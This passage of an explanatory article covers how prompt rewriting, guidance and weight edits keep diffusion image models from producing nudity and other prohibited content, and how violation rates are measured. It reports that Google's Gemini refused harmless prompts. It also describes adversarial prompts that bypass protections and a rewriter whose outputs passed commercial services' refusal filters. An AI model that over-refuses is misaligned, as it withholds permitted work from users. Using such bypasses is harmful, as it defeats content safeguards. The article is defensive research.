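# How prompts, guidance and fine-tuning keep diffusion models within safety and domain rules

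## How does a diffusion model turn a prompt into an image, and where can a rule be applied?

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a predicted part of it at each of many steps, until an image or some other kind of data remains. Most people know the technique from text-to-image systems, which turn a written prompt into a picture, but engineers also use it to generate other data, such as samples of porous material. The model learns from examples, usually a great many. The developers of Stable Diffusion, an openly released image model used in much of the safety research, trained it on more than 2.3 billion English image-text pairs from LAION-5B, a collection scraped from the web. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) reports that LAION-5B's creators labelled potentially inappropriate images but left them in, and that Stable Diffusion's developers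 did not remove them either.

A model trained on such a collection can break an operator's rules even when nothing in the prompt hints at prohibited content. Schramowski and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion the prompt "japanese body" and its equivalent for 49 other countries, generated 100 images for each, and checked them with a nudity detector. More than 75 per cent of the images for Japan showed explicit nudity, compared with an average of 35 per cent across the 50 countries. They chose the phrase because it is ambiguous (a web image search for such phrases also returns flags and charts of average builds), so the results show what the model associates with a nationality, not how often ordinary users encounter nudity. The model learned the association from the collection, where 90 per cent of the 100 images closest to "japanese body" showed explicit nudity, compared with an average of 22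 per cent for the 50 countries.

A list of forbidden words would not have caught that prompt and would miss most others like it. The same researchers collected 4,703 prompts by real users, choosing them because the resulting images resembled keywords for sex, violence, hate and similar themes. A standard toxicity scorer for text flagged 1.5 per cent of the prompts, while automatic detectors flagged 39 per cent of the images that Stable Diffusion made from them. The 39 per cent is too high because one of the detectors also flags harmless pictures, but this error is far too small to explain the difference.

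Some rules exclude content, such as a ban on nudity, and others require it. A materials engineer, for example, may need a generated sample whose porosity, the share of its volume that consists of empty pores, is exactly 20 per cent. A sample can look perfect and still break such a requirement because the property is missing or slightly off. Rules also differ in how much failure they tolerate. A preference only makes violations rarer, and a service that lets through one mildly bloody picture in a thousand may count that as success. A hard constraint has to hold for every output, exactly or within a stated tolerance, so a sample with 23 per cent porosity would be useless to the engineer. Exclusions can also be hard constraints, and requirements can be preferences. Most operators, for example, would like the exclusion of child sexual abuse material to be as strict as any engineering constraint.

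Some of these rules are now law. An EU ban on AI-generated child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate imagery took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Providers may market a system that can produce such material only with "adequate technical safeguards", according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release.

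### From prompt to image

*A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) describes the three components Stable Diffusion uses to turn a prompt such as "a lighthouse in fog" into an image: a text encoder, a denoising network and an image decoder. The text encoder is typically the text half of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. It splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns them into a sequence of vectors, the prompt embedding. The rest of the system works only from these vectors, and a prompt made of innocent words can have an embedding close to that of a prohibited prompt.

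Stable Diffusion generates an image by denoising a latent, a compressed representation of the image, because this takes much less computation than denoising every pixel. The two networks of an autoencoder translate between images and latents. One compresses images into latents, and the other, the decoder, restores them. To start a generation, the program fills a latent with random noise drawn from a Gaussian distribution.

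How the network gets from there to a lighthouse depends on what it learned in training. The training program takes the latent z of a real image and mixes in random noise n to get z_t = αz + σn, where t marks the noise level, and α shrinks and σ grows as that level rises. The network receives z_t, t and the embedding e of the image's caption, and outputs an estimate of n. This estimate, N(z_t, t, e), is the noise prediction. Training lowers its average squared error over images, noise levels and draws of noise:

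L = E[ ‖n − N(z_t, t, e)‖² ]

The training objective measures only the error in the predicted noise and has no term for nudity or porosity. A trained model therefore follows a rule only as far as its training images did and as far as it learned the pattern from them. It can have a small average error in the noise and still produce images with the wrong porosity every time.

During generation, the program has only the network's prediction to work from, because there is no real image behind the noise. Rearranging the mixing formula gives an estimate of the finished latent, (z_t − σN)/α. Stopping at the first estimate would give a poor result, since pure noise is compatible with almost any image. The sampler, the routine that applies the predictions, therefore goes only part of the way toward the estimate and runs the network again on the slightly cleaner latent. Schramowski and colleagues put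 the usual number of steps at around 50. The early steps largely fix the composition and the late ones fill in detail, so a correction at step 5 can change what the picture shows, while one at step 45 can do little more than adjust details.

The direction of the noise prediction determines which image emerges. Ho and Salimans (2022) point out in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* that the prediction N approximates a gradient, N ≈ −σ∇log p(z_t), where p(z_t) is the probability density of the noisy training data. Subtracting N moves the latent toward regions where training examples are denser. With a prompt, the density is that of examples with matching captions. For "japanese body", most of the nearby examples were nudes, so the latent moved toward nude images.

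The embedding influences this climb through cross-attention layers inside the denoising network. Xie, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations*, give the computation. For every region of the half-finished image, the layer forms a query vector from the image features f, so that Q = fW_Q. For every token, it forms a key and a value from the prompt embedding, K = eW_K and V = eW_V. It then compares each query with all the keys and blends the values accordingly:

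softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here d is the length of a key vector, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores in a workable range. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. A region where a tower is taking shape might give the token "lighthouse" a weight of 0.8 and "fog" a weight of 0.1, and so receive mostly the value vector for "lighthouse". The text enters the layer through W_K and W_V, so these matrices are obvious targets for removing a concept from a model.

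Most of this research examines versions of Stable Diffusion whose denoising network is a U-Net, which processes the latent at several resolutions. Newer systems often use a transformer instead. Lu (2026), a textbook on generative models, covers both designs, with Stable Diffusion 3 as a case study. A safety method built around the layers of one network needs redesigning for another. In either design, the decoder turns the latent into pixels after the last step.

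### Classifier-free guidance

In practice, the sampler amplifies the prompt's effect on the noise prediction using classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans introduced. Earlier work had steered diffusion models with a separate image classifier that developers had to train on noisy images. Ho and Salimans wanted the same effect from the diffusion model alone.

This requires one change to training. With some fixed probability, the training program replaces the caption with an empty one, so a single network learns to predict noise both with and without a prompt. At each generation step, the sampler runs the network twice on the same latent, producing an unconditional prediction u and a prompted prediction c.

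Bayes' rule supplies the missing classifier. The probability that a noisy latent z belongs to a given prompt is proportional to a ratio:

p(prompt | z) ∝ p(z | prompt) / p(z)

Taking logarithms turns the ratio into a difference, and each noise prediction is roughly −σ times the gradient of one of the two log densities. The gradient of the classifier is therefore −(c − u)/σ. Since the sampler subtracts noise predictions, adding a multiple of c − u to the prediction moves the latent toward a better fit with the prompt. Adding it w times to the prompted prediction gives c + w(c − u). With s = 1 + w, the same expression becomes:

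guided prediction = u + s(c − u)

At s = 0 the prompt has no effect, and at s = 1 the formula returns c, the prompted prediction. Setting s above 1 deliberately pushes the prediction past c.

A latent has thousands of entries, and the formula applies to each one separately. Suppose u is 0.10 and c is 0.30 in one entry, so the prompt raises the prediction by 0.20. With a scale of 7.5, the guided prediction is 0.10 + 7.5 × 0.20 = 1.60, more than five times c. If u and c are equal, guidance has no effect on that entry at any scale.

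The derivation assumes exact gradients. Ho and Salimans concede that a real network's predictions need not be the gradient of any function, so there may be no classifier whose gradient is c − u. The support for the formula is experimental. Raising the scale improved quality and reduced diversity, much as using a separate classifier had.

A toy example from the same paper illustrates the loss of diversity. It applies directly computed classifier guidance to three clusters of points in a plane, one for each class. As the guidance strength rises, the points of each class move away from the other classes and bunch up in a small region, and atypical points that could be mistaken for another class disappear. A user who asks for a lighthouse at a high scale can expect images that are clearly lighthouses but look rather alike. Schramowski and colleagues give scales up to 20 as typical and mention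 visible artefacts at high values.

Guidance also exaggerates associations the user did not intend, because the difference c − u contains everything the model associates with the prompt. If "japanese body" shifts the prediction toward nudity, guidance should multiply that shift by s too. An operator can compute a prediction for unwanted content and use the same arithmetic to push the sample away from it.

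### Where a rule can enter

An operator can apply a rule to this process by changing the prompt, the prediction at each step, or the weights of the model.

The prompt is the earliest place to apply a rule. The operator can rewrite the text before it reaches the encoder or alter the embedding, for example by removing the part that points toward a prohibited concept. Neither method changes the denoising network or the sampler, and rewriting the text works even when the operator can reach the model only through someone else's service. But no later step checks the result, so whatever the model associates with the new embedding still appears in the image. The prompt "japanese body", for example, contains no word that a rewriter would obviously remove.

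An operator can apply a rule by changing the prediction, u + s(c − u), while the image forms. A negative prompt replaces u with the prediction for unwanted text, while safety guidance adds a term that pushes away from a prohibited concept. The operator can set the strength separately for each request, so a children's app and a medical illustrator can share one model under different rules. Safety guidance needs an extra run of the network at every step to make a prediction for the unwanted concept.

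The operator changes the weights once, before any user types a prompt, and sampling then runs as before. The operator can fine-tune the model, which continues its training with a new objective, or directly calculate new values for a few matrices, usually W_K and W_V. Changing the weights matters most for models that anyone can download. A person running Stable Diffusion at home can delete a prompt rewriter or a guidance term from the code, but the changed weights are part of the downloaded file. However, the edited weights are used in every generation, including those unrelated to the rule. Xie and colleagues observe that erasing a concept this way assumes the model keeps its concepts at least partly separate. Where it does not, the edit would probably damage neighbouring concepts too.

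The two surveys classify retraining the text encoder differently. Xie and colleagues sort methods by the component they act on, so they group a retrained encoder with direct changes to the embedding. Kim and Qi sort methods by how the operator makes the change, so they put it under fine-tuning. Kim and Qi's grouping is more useful here because retraining makes a lasting change to the encoder's weights, even though it affects the image only through the embedding. They count it as an advantage that the retrained encoder can be used in any other model that uses CLIP. For the same reason, a user could presumably put the original encoder back.

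Data filters remove prohibited images before training, and output filters withhold finished images. Both leave the generation process alone and are a separate subject. The other interventions are still needed alongside these filters. Schramowski and colleagues found that the biased link to nudity was weaker but still present in Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers had filtered sexual images out of the training data. They also found that a public website was generating images with Stable Diffusion, apparently without any output filter.

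## How is a violation counted, and how far can the numbers be trusted?

Researchers compare safety methods by their violation rate, the share of generated images that break the rule. To measure it, they need a set of prompts and a judge for the images, and the choice of either can change the measured rate as much as the safety method does.

### The I2P prompts

Schramowski and colleagues collected 4,703 user prompts into a test set called I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts), which many later papers use. It covers seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. The researchers described these with 26 keywords and phrases and searched for each on Lexica, a public site that stores Stable Diffusion users' images with their prompts. They kept the prompts behind each search's top 250 results and removed duplicates. Lexica ranks images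 by how well their CLIP embeddings match the search text, so a prompt could enter the set without mentioning the category.

This helps explain why the toxicity scorer flagged only 1.5 per cent of the prompts, or about 70. Even if every image from those prompts had been flagged, blocking them would have reduced the share of flagged images only from 39 per cent to about 38. A filter written for image prompts, with words like "naked" on its list, would presumably catch more than a general toxicity scorer. But Schramowski and colleagues saw no apparent link between the prompts' frequent words and inappropriate images, so a longer list would probably be of limited help.

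I2P is better suited to comparing a model with and without protection than to predicting what a service will produce. Since its prompts had already led to suspicious images, ordinary users should see a rate well below 39 per cent.

### Detectors and judges

Schramowski and colleagues generated ten images per prompt, about 47,000 for each model they tested. That was too many to judge by hand, so they used two programs. NudeNet searches an image for exposed body parts and gives each one it finds a confidence score. Q16 covers a wider range of harms. It turns the image into a CLIP embedding and compares it with a fixed set of embeddings for safe and unsafe content, as *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) explains. Q16's training photographs include almost no nudity, so the researchers counted an image as inappropriate if either program flagged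 it. *UnsafeBench* (2024) cites several other evaluations that combine the two.

Researchers using NudeNet have to decide which exposed body parts count as a violation and how high the confidence score for a detection must be. Schramowski and colleagues counted only exposed genitalia. *SHIFT* (2026) counts nine kinds of exposure, including feet, armpits and bellies, with a confidence threshold of 0.6. *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* (2024) uses a threshold of 0.45 for one image model and 0.6 for another, to match the earlier papers it uses for comparison.

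The choice of which body parts to count can decide the result. *ScaleErasure* (2026) breaks down NudeNet's counts on I2P for an image generator that is not a diffusion model, although NudeNet works the same way on its images. Without protection there were 1,042 detections, including 485 of armpits, 195 of bellies and 3 of genitalia. UCE, a method that edits the cross-attention matrices, reduced the total by 38 per cent to 646, but nearly all of the reduction came from armpits, which fell to 104. Detections of female breasts rose from 283 to 303 and those of genitalia from 3 to 22.

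Detectors also miss violations. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested NudeNet and Q16 on labelled images. When NudeNet flagged a generated image as nude, it was right more than 99 per cent of the time, but it found only 57 per cent of the nude images. Q16 found 6 per cent. The images were generated from prompts with and without the word for nudity, so if the labels simply follow the prompts, some of the misses may be pictures that came out clothed. If the 57 per cent figure is right, a measured rate of 10 per cent corresponds to a true rate of about 17.5 per cent.

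Newer evaluations often use a multimodal model, which reads both pictures and text and can follow written instructions about what counts as a violation. *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (Kim, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested unprotected Stable Diffusion on I2P prompts and reported a violation rate of 29.7 per cent with NudeNet and 51.0 per cent with ImageGuard, a checker built on a multimodal model.

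*Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Kil, Nam and colleagues, 2026) compared the judgements of a multimodal model, Qwen3-VL-8B, with those of people. Twenty annotators sorted 400 images into four classes: safe, partial violation, full violation and not relevant. For the 328 images with at least three votes, the model chose the same class as the human majority 62 per cent of the time, or 83 per cent if safe and partial count as one class. On that looser measure, agreement ranged from 70 per cent for harassment to 93 per cent for sexual content. The model was much too strict, labelling 85 images as full violations when the annotators agreed on only 32 of them. It missed just 2 of the 34 full violations that the annotators found.

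Detectors such as NudeNet treat an image as safe even if a method has reduced it to noise. The "not relevant" class helps identify such failures. For nudity, it means that the image contains no person. Kil and colleagues tested RECE, another method that edits weights, on Ring-A-Bell, a set of 79 adversarial prompts, which are designed to get past protections. Qwen3-VL found no full violations, but 46 per cent of the images contained no person.

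The choice of judge can reverse a ranking. On the same Ring-A-Bell prompts, NudeNet at a confidence of 0.8 flagged 11.4 per cent of the images from Kil and colleagues' own method, EBSG, and 1.3 per cent of those from a rival combination, SAFREE with SGF. Qwen3-VL found full violations in 2.5 per cent of the EBSG images and 7.6 per cent of the rival's. Qwen3-VL's instructions explain some of the difference between the judges. They class a topless person who is wearing bottoms as a partial violation, which Kil and colleagues count as a success for the safety method. Kil and colleagues publish both sets of results but use Qwen3-VL's, which favour EBSG, as their main measure.

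Kim and colleagues also asked people to choose the best result from four erasure methods, considering both the removal and the rest of the picture. People chose the researchers' own method 49.2 per cent of the time, while GPT-5.2 chose it 74.0 per cent of the time in the same comparison. The method came first both times, but its lead was much larger with the automated judge.

### Correcting for false alarms

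A detector that flags harmless images makes a safety method look less effective than it is, because the false alarms remain after the violations have gone. If the detector misses nothing, the measured rate m depends on the true rate t and the false-positive rate f, the share of harmless images that it flags:

m = t + f(1 − t), so t = (m − f) / (1 − f)

Schramowski and colleagues estimated the false-positive rate, f, at about 9 per cent for NudeNet and Q16 combined. This was the share of images still flagged at the strongest setting of their safety guidance, and they assumed that most of these images were harmless. At a milder setting, the measured rate fell from 39 per cent to 13 per cent, a cut of 67 per cent. As an illustration, subtracting f from each rate and dividing by 1 − f gives 0.30/0.91, or about 33 per cent, for the first and 0.04/0.91, or about 4 per cent, for the second, which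 makes the cut 87 per cent.

The corrected figure depends heavily on the false-positive rate, f. If f were 5 per cent, the cut would be 76 per cent. Schramowski and colleagues' estimate that f is 9 per cent assumes that their strongest setting works almost perfectly.

Missed violations don't change the size of the cut if the detector misses the same share before and after the safety method is applied. If the detector finds only a share r of the violations, the denominator becomes r − f. Both true rates are then higher, but by the same factor, so the cut remains 87 per cent. A safety method that leaves subtler violations, which the detector is more likely to miss, would look more effective than it is.

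### Measuring the damage

A model that produced a grey square for every prompt would have a violation rate of zero, so researchers also report unintended damage to the model's output, usually measured by FID, CLIP score or LPIPS.

FID (Fréchet Inception distance) compares two sets of images, often generated pictures and real photographs. An image-recognition network turns each image into a list of features, and the formula compares the mean μ and the covariance Σ of those features in the two sets:

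FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

A lower value means that the sets are more alike. CLIP score measures how well an image fits its prompt, using the cosine similarity between their CLIP embeddings, so higher is better. LPIPS compares two images using a neural network's internal features. It can measure how much a safety method changed the picture that the same prompt and starting noise would otherwise have produced, and a low value means a small change.

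None of the three detects violations. Liu and colleagues compared CLIP scores for images with and without nudity and found that the ranges overlapped too much to separate them. A damaged model can also score well, because evaluators usually compute FID and CLIP score on captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. *SafeCFG* (2024), for example, uses 30,000 of these captions. In the tests by Kil and colleagues, RECE had a better FID on COCO captions than Safe Latent Diffusion at any setting, even though RECE lost the person in nearly half of the Ring-A-Bell images.

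FID also depends on the reference images. Kil and colleagues compare images from ESD, an early fine-tuning method, with those of the unprotected model and report an FID of 4.91. Kim and colleagues report 18.65 for ESD, but the unprotected model itself scores 17.56 in their evaluation.

### Small test sets

Many adversarial sets contain only about a hundred prompts, which is too few to rule out a low violation rate. Suppose a method produces no violations in 95 prompts, with one image each. If the true violation rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^95, which equals 5 per cent, the usual cut-off, when p ≈ 0.031. The result is therefore compatible with a true rate of about 3 per cent, or about 31,000 violations in a million similar prompts. Ruling out a rate above one in a thousand would take about 3,000 outputs without a violation, so a small test set cannot establish that a method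 satisfies a hard constraint.

Results also vary with the random seed, the number that fixes the starting noise. Kil and colleagues ran some of their nudity tests three times and measured the safety rate, the share of images that Qwen3-VL rated safe or only partly in violation. On Ring-A-Bell, SAFREE averaged 84.8 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.8 points. Adding SGF raised the average to 86.6 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. In a test like this, a difference of less than two points between methods could easily be chance.

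### Ordinary and adversarial prompts

Tests with ordinary prompts measure how often a model produces a prohibited image when the user is not trying to break a rule, while tests with adversarial prompts measure how often deliberate attempts succeed. Papers call the violation rate on adversarial prompts the attack success rate, and its complement the defence success rate. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, ESD had a violation rate of 8 per cent on the I2P prompts, as measured by ImageGuard. Its attack success rate on Ring-A-Bell was 67.4 per cent, equivalent to a defence success rate of 32.6 per cent.

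A good result on one kind of prompt does not guarantee a good result on the other. In *M-ErasureBench*, Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) removed ten everyday concepts such as "airplane" from Stable Diffusion and used an object detector to check whether they still appeared.

| Method | Concept appears, ordinary prompts | Concept appears, adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 96.1% | 95.0% |
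| ESD | 26.5% | 66.7% |
| UCE | 18.5% | 36.9% |
| Receler | 15.0% | 14.8% |

UCE and Receler differ by only 3.5 points on ordinary prompts. On adversarial prompts they differ by 22 points, probably because Receler's training included such prompts. A school that wants to spare pupils accidental nudity could reasonably give more weight to the results on ordinary prompts, while a company that releases its model for anyone to download needs the results on adversarial ones.

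Ruined images can also count towards a high defence success rate. In Kil and colleagues' test on Ring-A-Bell, RECE's defence success rate is 100 per cent if only full violations count as successful attacks. Its safety rate is 54 per cent, because that measure does not count an image without a person as safe.

### Comparing results from different papers

Two papers report very different violation rates on Ring-A-Bell prompts for the same unprotected model, Stable Diffusion 1.4. Kim and colleagues report violations on 100 per cent of the prompts, and their percentages fit a set of 95. Kil and colleagues used 79 prompts and report 63 per cent with NudeNet and 51 per cent with Qwen3-VL, counting only full violations. Bringing the rate down to 50 per cent would therefore halve Kim and colleagues' figure but lower the Qwen3-VL figure by only one percentage point.

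I2P results vary for similar reasons. Schramowski and colleagues used all 4,703 prompts, but Kil and colleagues used only the 60 in each category with the worst Q16 ratings. Comparisons within one table are safer if every method was tested with the same prompts, seeds and judge. Even the size of a reduction is hard to compare between papers, because false alarms and missed violations affect it differently in each.

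Much of the evidence still comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022. Weng and colleagues used it as their base model in 2025, and both Kim and colleagues and Kil and colleagues ran their main tests on it in 2026. Using the same model makes methods easier to compare, but their ranking may not carry over to newer models. Kil and colleagues repeated their I2P test on the transformer-based Stable Diffusion 3. SAFREE's average safety rate was higher than RECE's on version 1.4 (54.5 per cent against 37.6) but lower on version 3 (47.9 per cent against 51.0).

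## How much can be achieved by changing the prompt?

An operator can change either the text of a prompt or its embedding. Changing the embedding can remove one part of a word's meaning and leave the rest, but it requires access to the system's internals. The newer methods of both kinds remove more than three quarters of the violations on I2P prompts in their developers' own tests, but some remove far less on adversarial prompts.

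### Rewriting by a language model

Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Prompt Optimizer for Safe Text-to-Image Generation*, built an early rewriter called POSI. They trained LLaMA, a language model with 7 billion parameters, in two stages. In the first, GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote I2P prompts into safer versions, and LLaMA learned to imitate 3,390 of these rewrites. In the second, LLaMA rewrote 842 other prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated ten images from each result, and a reinforcement learning program adjusted LLaMA to raise this reward:

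reward = 5(1 − q) + min(0.31, a) − β log(π / π₀)

Here q is the Q16 detector's confidence that the image is inappropriate, and a is the CLIP similarity between the image and the rewritten prompt. The last term, weighted by β, keeps the model close to its first-stage version by comparing π and π₀, the probabilities that the current and first-stage models give to the rewrite.

The reward puts far more weight on safety than on fidelity. The safety term can reach 5 and the similarity term only 0.31, so lowering q from 0.50 to 0.43 raises the reward by more than the similarity term ever can. The similarity term also uses the rewritten prompt, so a rewrite that drops half of the user's request doesn't lower it. Wu and colleagues used the rewritten prompt because it made training more stable and because the early rewrites stayed close to the originals.

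The researchers tested POSI on 300 I2P prompts, 50 from each of six categories. The share of images that Q16 or NudeNet flagged fell from 49 per cent to 24. Q16 had also supplied the reward, so LLaMA might have learned to avoid Q16's flags without making the images safer. The researchers therefore repeated the count with a classifier not used in training, and the rate again fell by about half, from 25 per cent to 13. When LLaMA had only the first stage of training, Q16 or NudeNet still flagged 38 per cent of images, so more than half of the drop from 49 to 24 per cent came from rewarding LLaMA based on the images.

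When the researchers combined POSI with methods that change the guidance, the similarity between the images and the users' original prompts fell by an average of 12 per cent. They also wrote 20 prompts that both DALL-E 3 and Midjourney, two commercial image services, had refused. After POSI rewrote them, DALL-E 3 accepted 18 and Midjourney 19. Passing a filter is useful only if the resulting images are safe, and the researchers examined the images only in case studies.

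POSI has no detector to decide which prompts need rewriting, and it doesn't check the finished image. *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds both in a system called VALOR. VALOR first looks for blocklisted words. It also compares the prompt's embedding with those of known unsafe phrases, which can catch paraphrases. To find elements that are offensive only in combination, such as pole dancing in a parliament, it checks whether the prompt resembles both a sensitive place and an unsuitable act. Finally, it analyses the grammar for words like "forbidden" attached to an unsafe act.

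If VALOR finds no problem in the prompt, the prompt goes to the image model unchanged. Otherwise, a language model rewrites it using instructions for the type of problem found, and VALOR checks the new text. An image checker then examines the picture. If the picture fails, VALOR can add a phrase such as "in artistic illustration style, with safe and respectful composition" to the prompt and generate another.

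On I2P's sexual prompts, VALOR lowered Stable Diffusion 1.4's violation rate from 32.1 per cent to 7.3 per cent. On 500 prompts from the web forum 4chan, the rate fell from 16.8 per cent to 0.4 per cent. Zhao and colleagues describe VALOR as the best method in both tests. In their own I2P results, however, the rate was slightly lower for RECE, which edits weights (7.1 per cent), and slightly higher for SAFREE, which edits the embedding (7.8 per cent), though differences this small mean little.

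VALOR's effect on fidelity is harder to judge. The CLIP score on the sexual prompts rose from 26.7 to 27.7, but removing sexual content that the user asked for should make an image fit the request less well, so the researchers probably compared the images with the rewritten prompts. LPIPS is more informative here. The images differed from the unprotected ones by 0.81 to 0.90, depending on the language model. In the same paper, images generated from COCO captions have an LPIPS of 0.84, apparently measured against the photographs the captions describe. A VALOR image therefore resembles the original about as much as a generated image resembles a photograph with the same caption.

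The detector matters as much as the rewriter. Zhao and colleagues wrote 412 prompts about behaviour in places such as mosques and war memorials, around 40 per cent of them harmless. The full VALOR system wrongly treated 6.5 per cent of the harmless prompts as unsafe and missed 11.2 per cent of the unsafe ones. Without the detector, it missed no unsafe prompts but rewrote every harmless one. Using a language model added 0.6 to 2.5 seconds per prompt.

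A capable language model can also detect harmful prompts itself. *Test-Time Scaling for Safe Text-Guided Image Generation via Intermediate Clean Estimates* (2026) approximates POSI by prompting GPT-4o-mini, without further training. The model must return a harmless prompt unchanged, "character-for-character", and never add details. In *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation* (2025), a model that can read images examines the prompt together with the image generated from it, then keeps or rewrites the prompt. This lets the model respond to problems that appear only in the image, but it requires generating at least one image first.

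### Adding words that require content

Operators can also add words to a prompt to require something in the image. If a user asks for "a doctor", for example, a program can notice that the prompt gives no gender or ethnicity and add a randomly chosen one, so that users as a group see a range of doctors. It is hard to tell when the addition fits, because a prompt can imply an ethnicity without naming one, as "a Viking raider in the year 900" largely does.

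In February 2024, users who asked Google's Gemini for pictures of historical figures, such as German soldiers of 1943, received images of people whose ethnicity did not fit the setting. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people. On 23 February, senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan gave two causes in a post on the company's blog, "Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better." Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had failed to account for cases where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and was refusing harmless prompts.

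The suggestion that Google made hidden changes to users' prompts came from the press, not from Raghavan. In the Washington Post, for example, Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, suggested that Google might have been adding diversity terms to prompts without showing users, or generating more images than it displayed and choosing among them by skin tone. Raghavan's word "tuning" could cover hidden additions to prompts, changes to the model's weights, or both. The case shows that an operator can apply a content requirement far too broadly, but it is weak evidence about adding words to prompts.

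### Removing the unsafe part of an embedding

Rewriting a prompt replaces whole words, which often carry both wanted and unwanted meaning. *SAFREE* (Yoon, Yu and colleagues, 2024) is designed to separate the two meanings inside the embedding. The operator lists phrases for the prohibited concept, such as "sexual acts" and "pornography". The text encoder turns each phrase into a vector, and these vectors span an unsafe subspace, which contains every direction that can be built by combining them.

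SAFREE first looks for the tokens that bring the prompt close to this subspace. It removes one token at a time, averages the vectors of the others, and measures how far the average lies from the subspace. A token is probably responsible for the closeness if removing it leaves the average unusually far away, so SAFREE marks a token when this distance is more than 1 per cent above the mean distance for the other tokens.

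Suppose that embeddings had only two dimensions, the unsafe direction was (1, 0), and a prompt had three tokens: (3, 4), (1, 8) and (2, 9). The distance from the unsafe direction is then the second coordinate. Without (3, 4), the other two tokens average (1.5, 8.5), at a distance of 8.5. Leaving out (1, 8) gives a distance of 6.5, and leaving out (2, 9) gives 6. The mean of 6.5 and 6 is 6.25, well below 8.5, so SAFREE marks only (3, 4).

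It then removes the unsafe part of the marked token by projection. If the columns of a matrix C are the unsafe phrase vectors, the part of a token p that lies in the unsafe subspace is:

C(CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀp

Suppose the only unsafe direction is (1, 0) and a token's embedding is (3, 4). The embedding's component in the unsafe direction is (3, 0). Subtracting it leaves (0, 4), which keeps the rest of the token's meaning.

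SAFREE then applies a second projection, which moves the result back into the space spanned by the prompt's own averaged vectors. Yoon and colleagues do this because vectors unlike anything in the original prompt can damage the image. In the toy example, the averages span the whole plane, so (0, 4) does not change. A real prompt has at most a few dozen vectors in a space of 768 dimensions, so the second projection can bring back some of what the first removed. If all the averages in the toy example lay on the line through the origin and (1, 1), the second projection would turn (0, 4) into (2, 2), restoring two of the three unsafe units.

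The sampler uses the cleaned embedding only up to a certain step, presumably counting from the start, when the composition forms. The cut-off depends on the cosine similarity between the original embedding p and its projected version p′:

cut-off = 10 × sigmoid(1 − cos(p, p′))

The cut-off is step 5 if the two embeddings point the same way and step 7 if they are at right angles, so the adjustment for risky prompts is quite small. During these steps, SAFREE also weakens some of the denoising network's coarse features, which mostly determine the layout and style of the image.

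The researchers tested SAFREE on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with I2P and four sets of adversarial nudity prompts.

| Prompt set | Violation rate, unprotected | Violation rate, SAFREE |
|---|---|---|
| I2P | 17.8% | 3.4% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 83.1% | 11.4% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 69.7% | 28.2% |
| P4D | 98.7% | 38.4% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 95.7% | 58.5% |

SAFREE's results vary widely across the sets of adversarial prompts. Attackers build these prompts by searching for text, sometimes unreadable, that produces the prohibited image. An adversarial prompt may spread the prohibited concept over many tokens. No single token would then stand out to SAFREE, which compares tokens only with others in the same prompt. This could explain some of the failures on MMA-Diffusion, although Yoon and colleagues did not test it.

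The projection itself contributes less than the design suggests, and most of the protection seems to come from finding the right tokens. When the researchers blanked the marked tokens instead of projecting them, the violation rate on MMA-Diffusion was 51.2 per cent, compared with 59.7 for projection alone. Blanking did slightly worse on P4D and raised the FID on harmless captions from 36.5 to 37.6.

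SAFREE also changes the images generated from harmless prompts. Yoon and colleagues computed FID against the unprotected model's images, so a method that left these images unchanged would score zero. SAFREE scored 36.4. Its images still fit their captions, with a CLIP score of 31.1 compared with 31.3 for the unprotected model. When SAFREE was used to remove Van Gogh's style, GPT-4o recognised that style in 35 per cent of the images, down from 95 per cent, but its recognition of other artists' styles also fell, from 95 per cent to 85 per cent.

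SAFREE needs no training, and an operator can change which concepts it targets by editing the list of phrases. It also works on newer models and on models with already modified weights. On the transformer-based Stable Diffusion 3, it cut the violation rate on MMA-Diffusion from 52.8 per cent to 16.5, but on Ring-A-Bell only from 64.6 to 43.0. Generating an image with SAFREE took about 45 per cent longer than with a model whose weights had been edited.

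PromptSan uses a classifier instead of a list of phrases. In *NSFW-Classifier Guided Prompt Sanitization for Safe Text-to-Image Generation*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe two versions. The first uses a classifier trained to estimate, from the prompt embedding, the probability that the prompt is harmful. If the estimate is too high, the program calculates how strongly each token affects it, selects the most influential tokens, and moves their vectors in small steps in the direction that lowers the estimate. The second version adds a learned suffix of 20 tokens to any prompt that the classifier flags. The researchers also used an image classifier to train the suffix, because a prompt can pass the text classifier and still produce a prohibited picture.

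On I2P, NudeNet found 659 exposed body parts in the images of unprotected Stable Diffusion 1.4. The token edits reduced this count to 43, and the suffix reduced it to 38. The reductions extended beyond armpits and bellies to female breasts, for which detections fell from 289 to 19 with the token edits and to 9 with the suffix.

### Learned soft prompts and redirection

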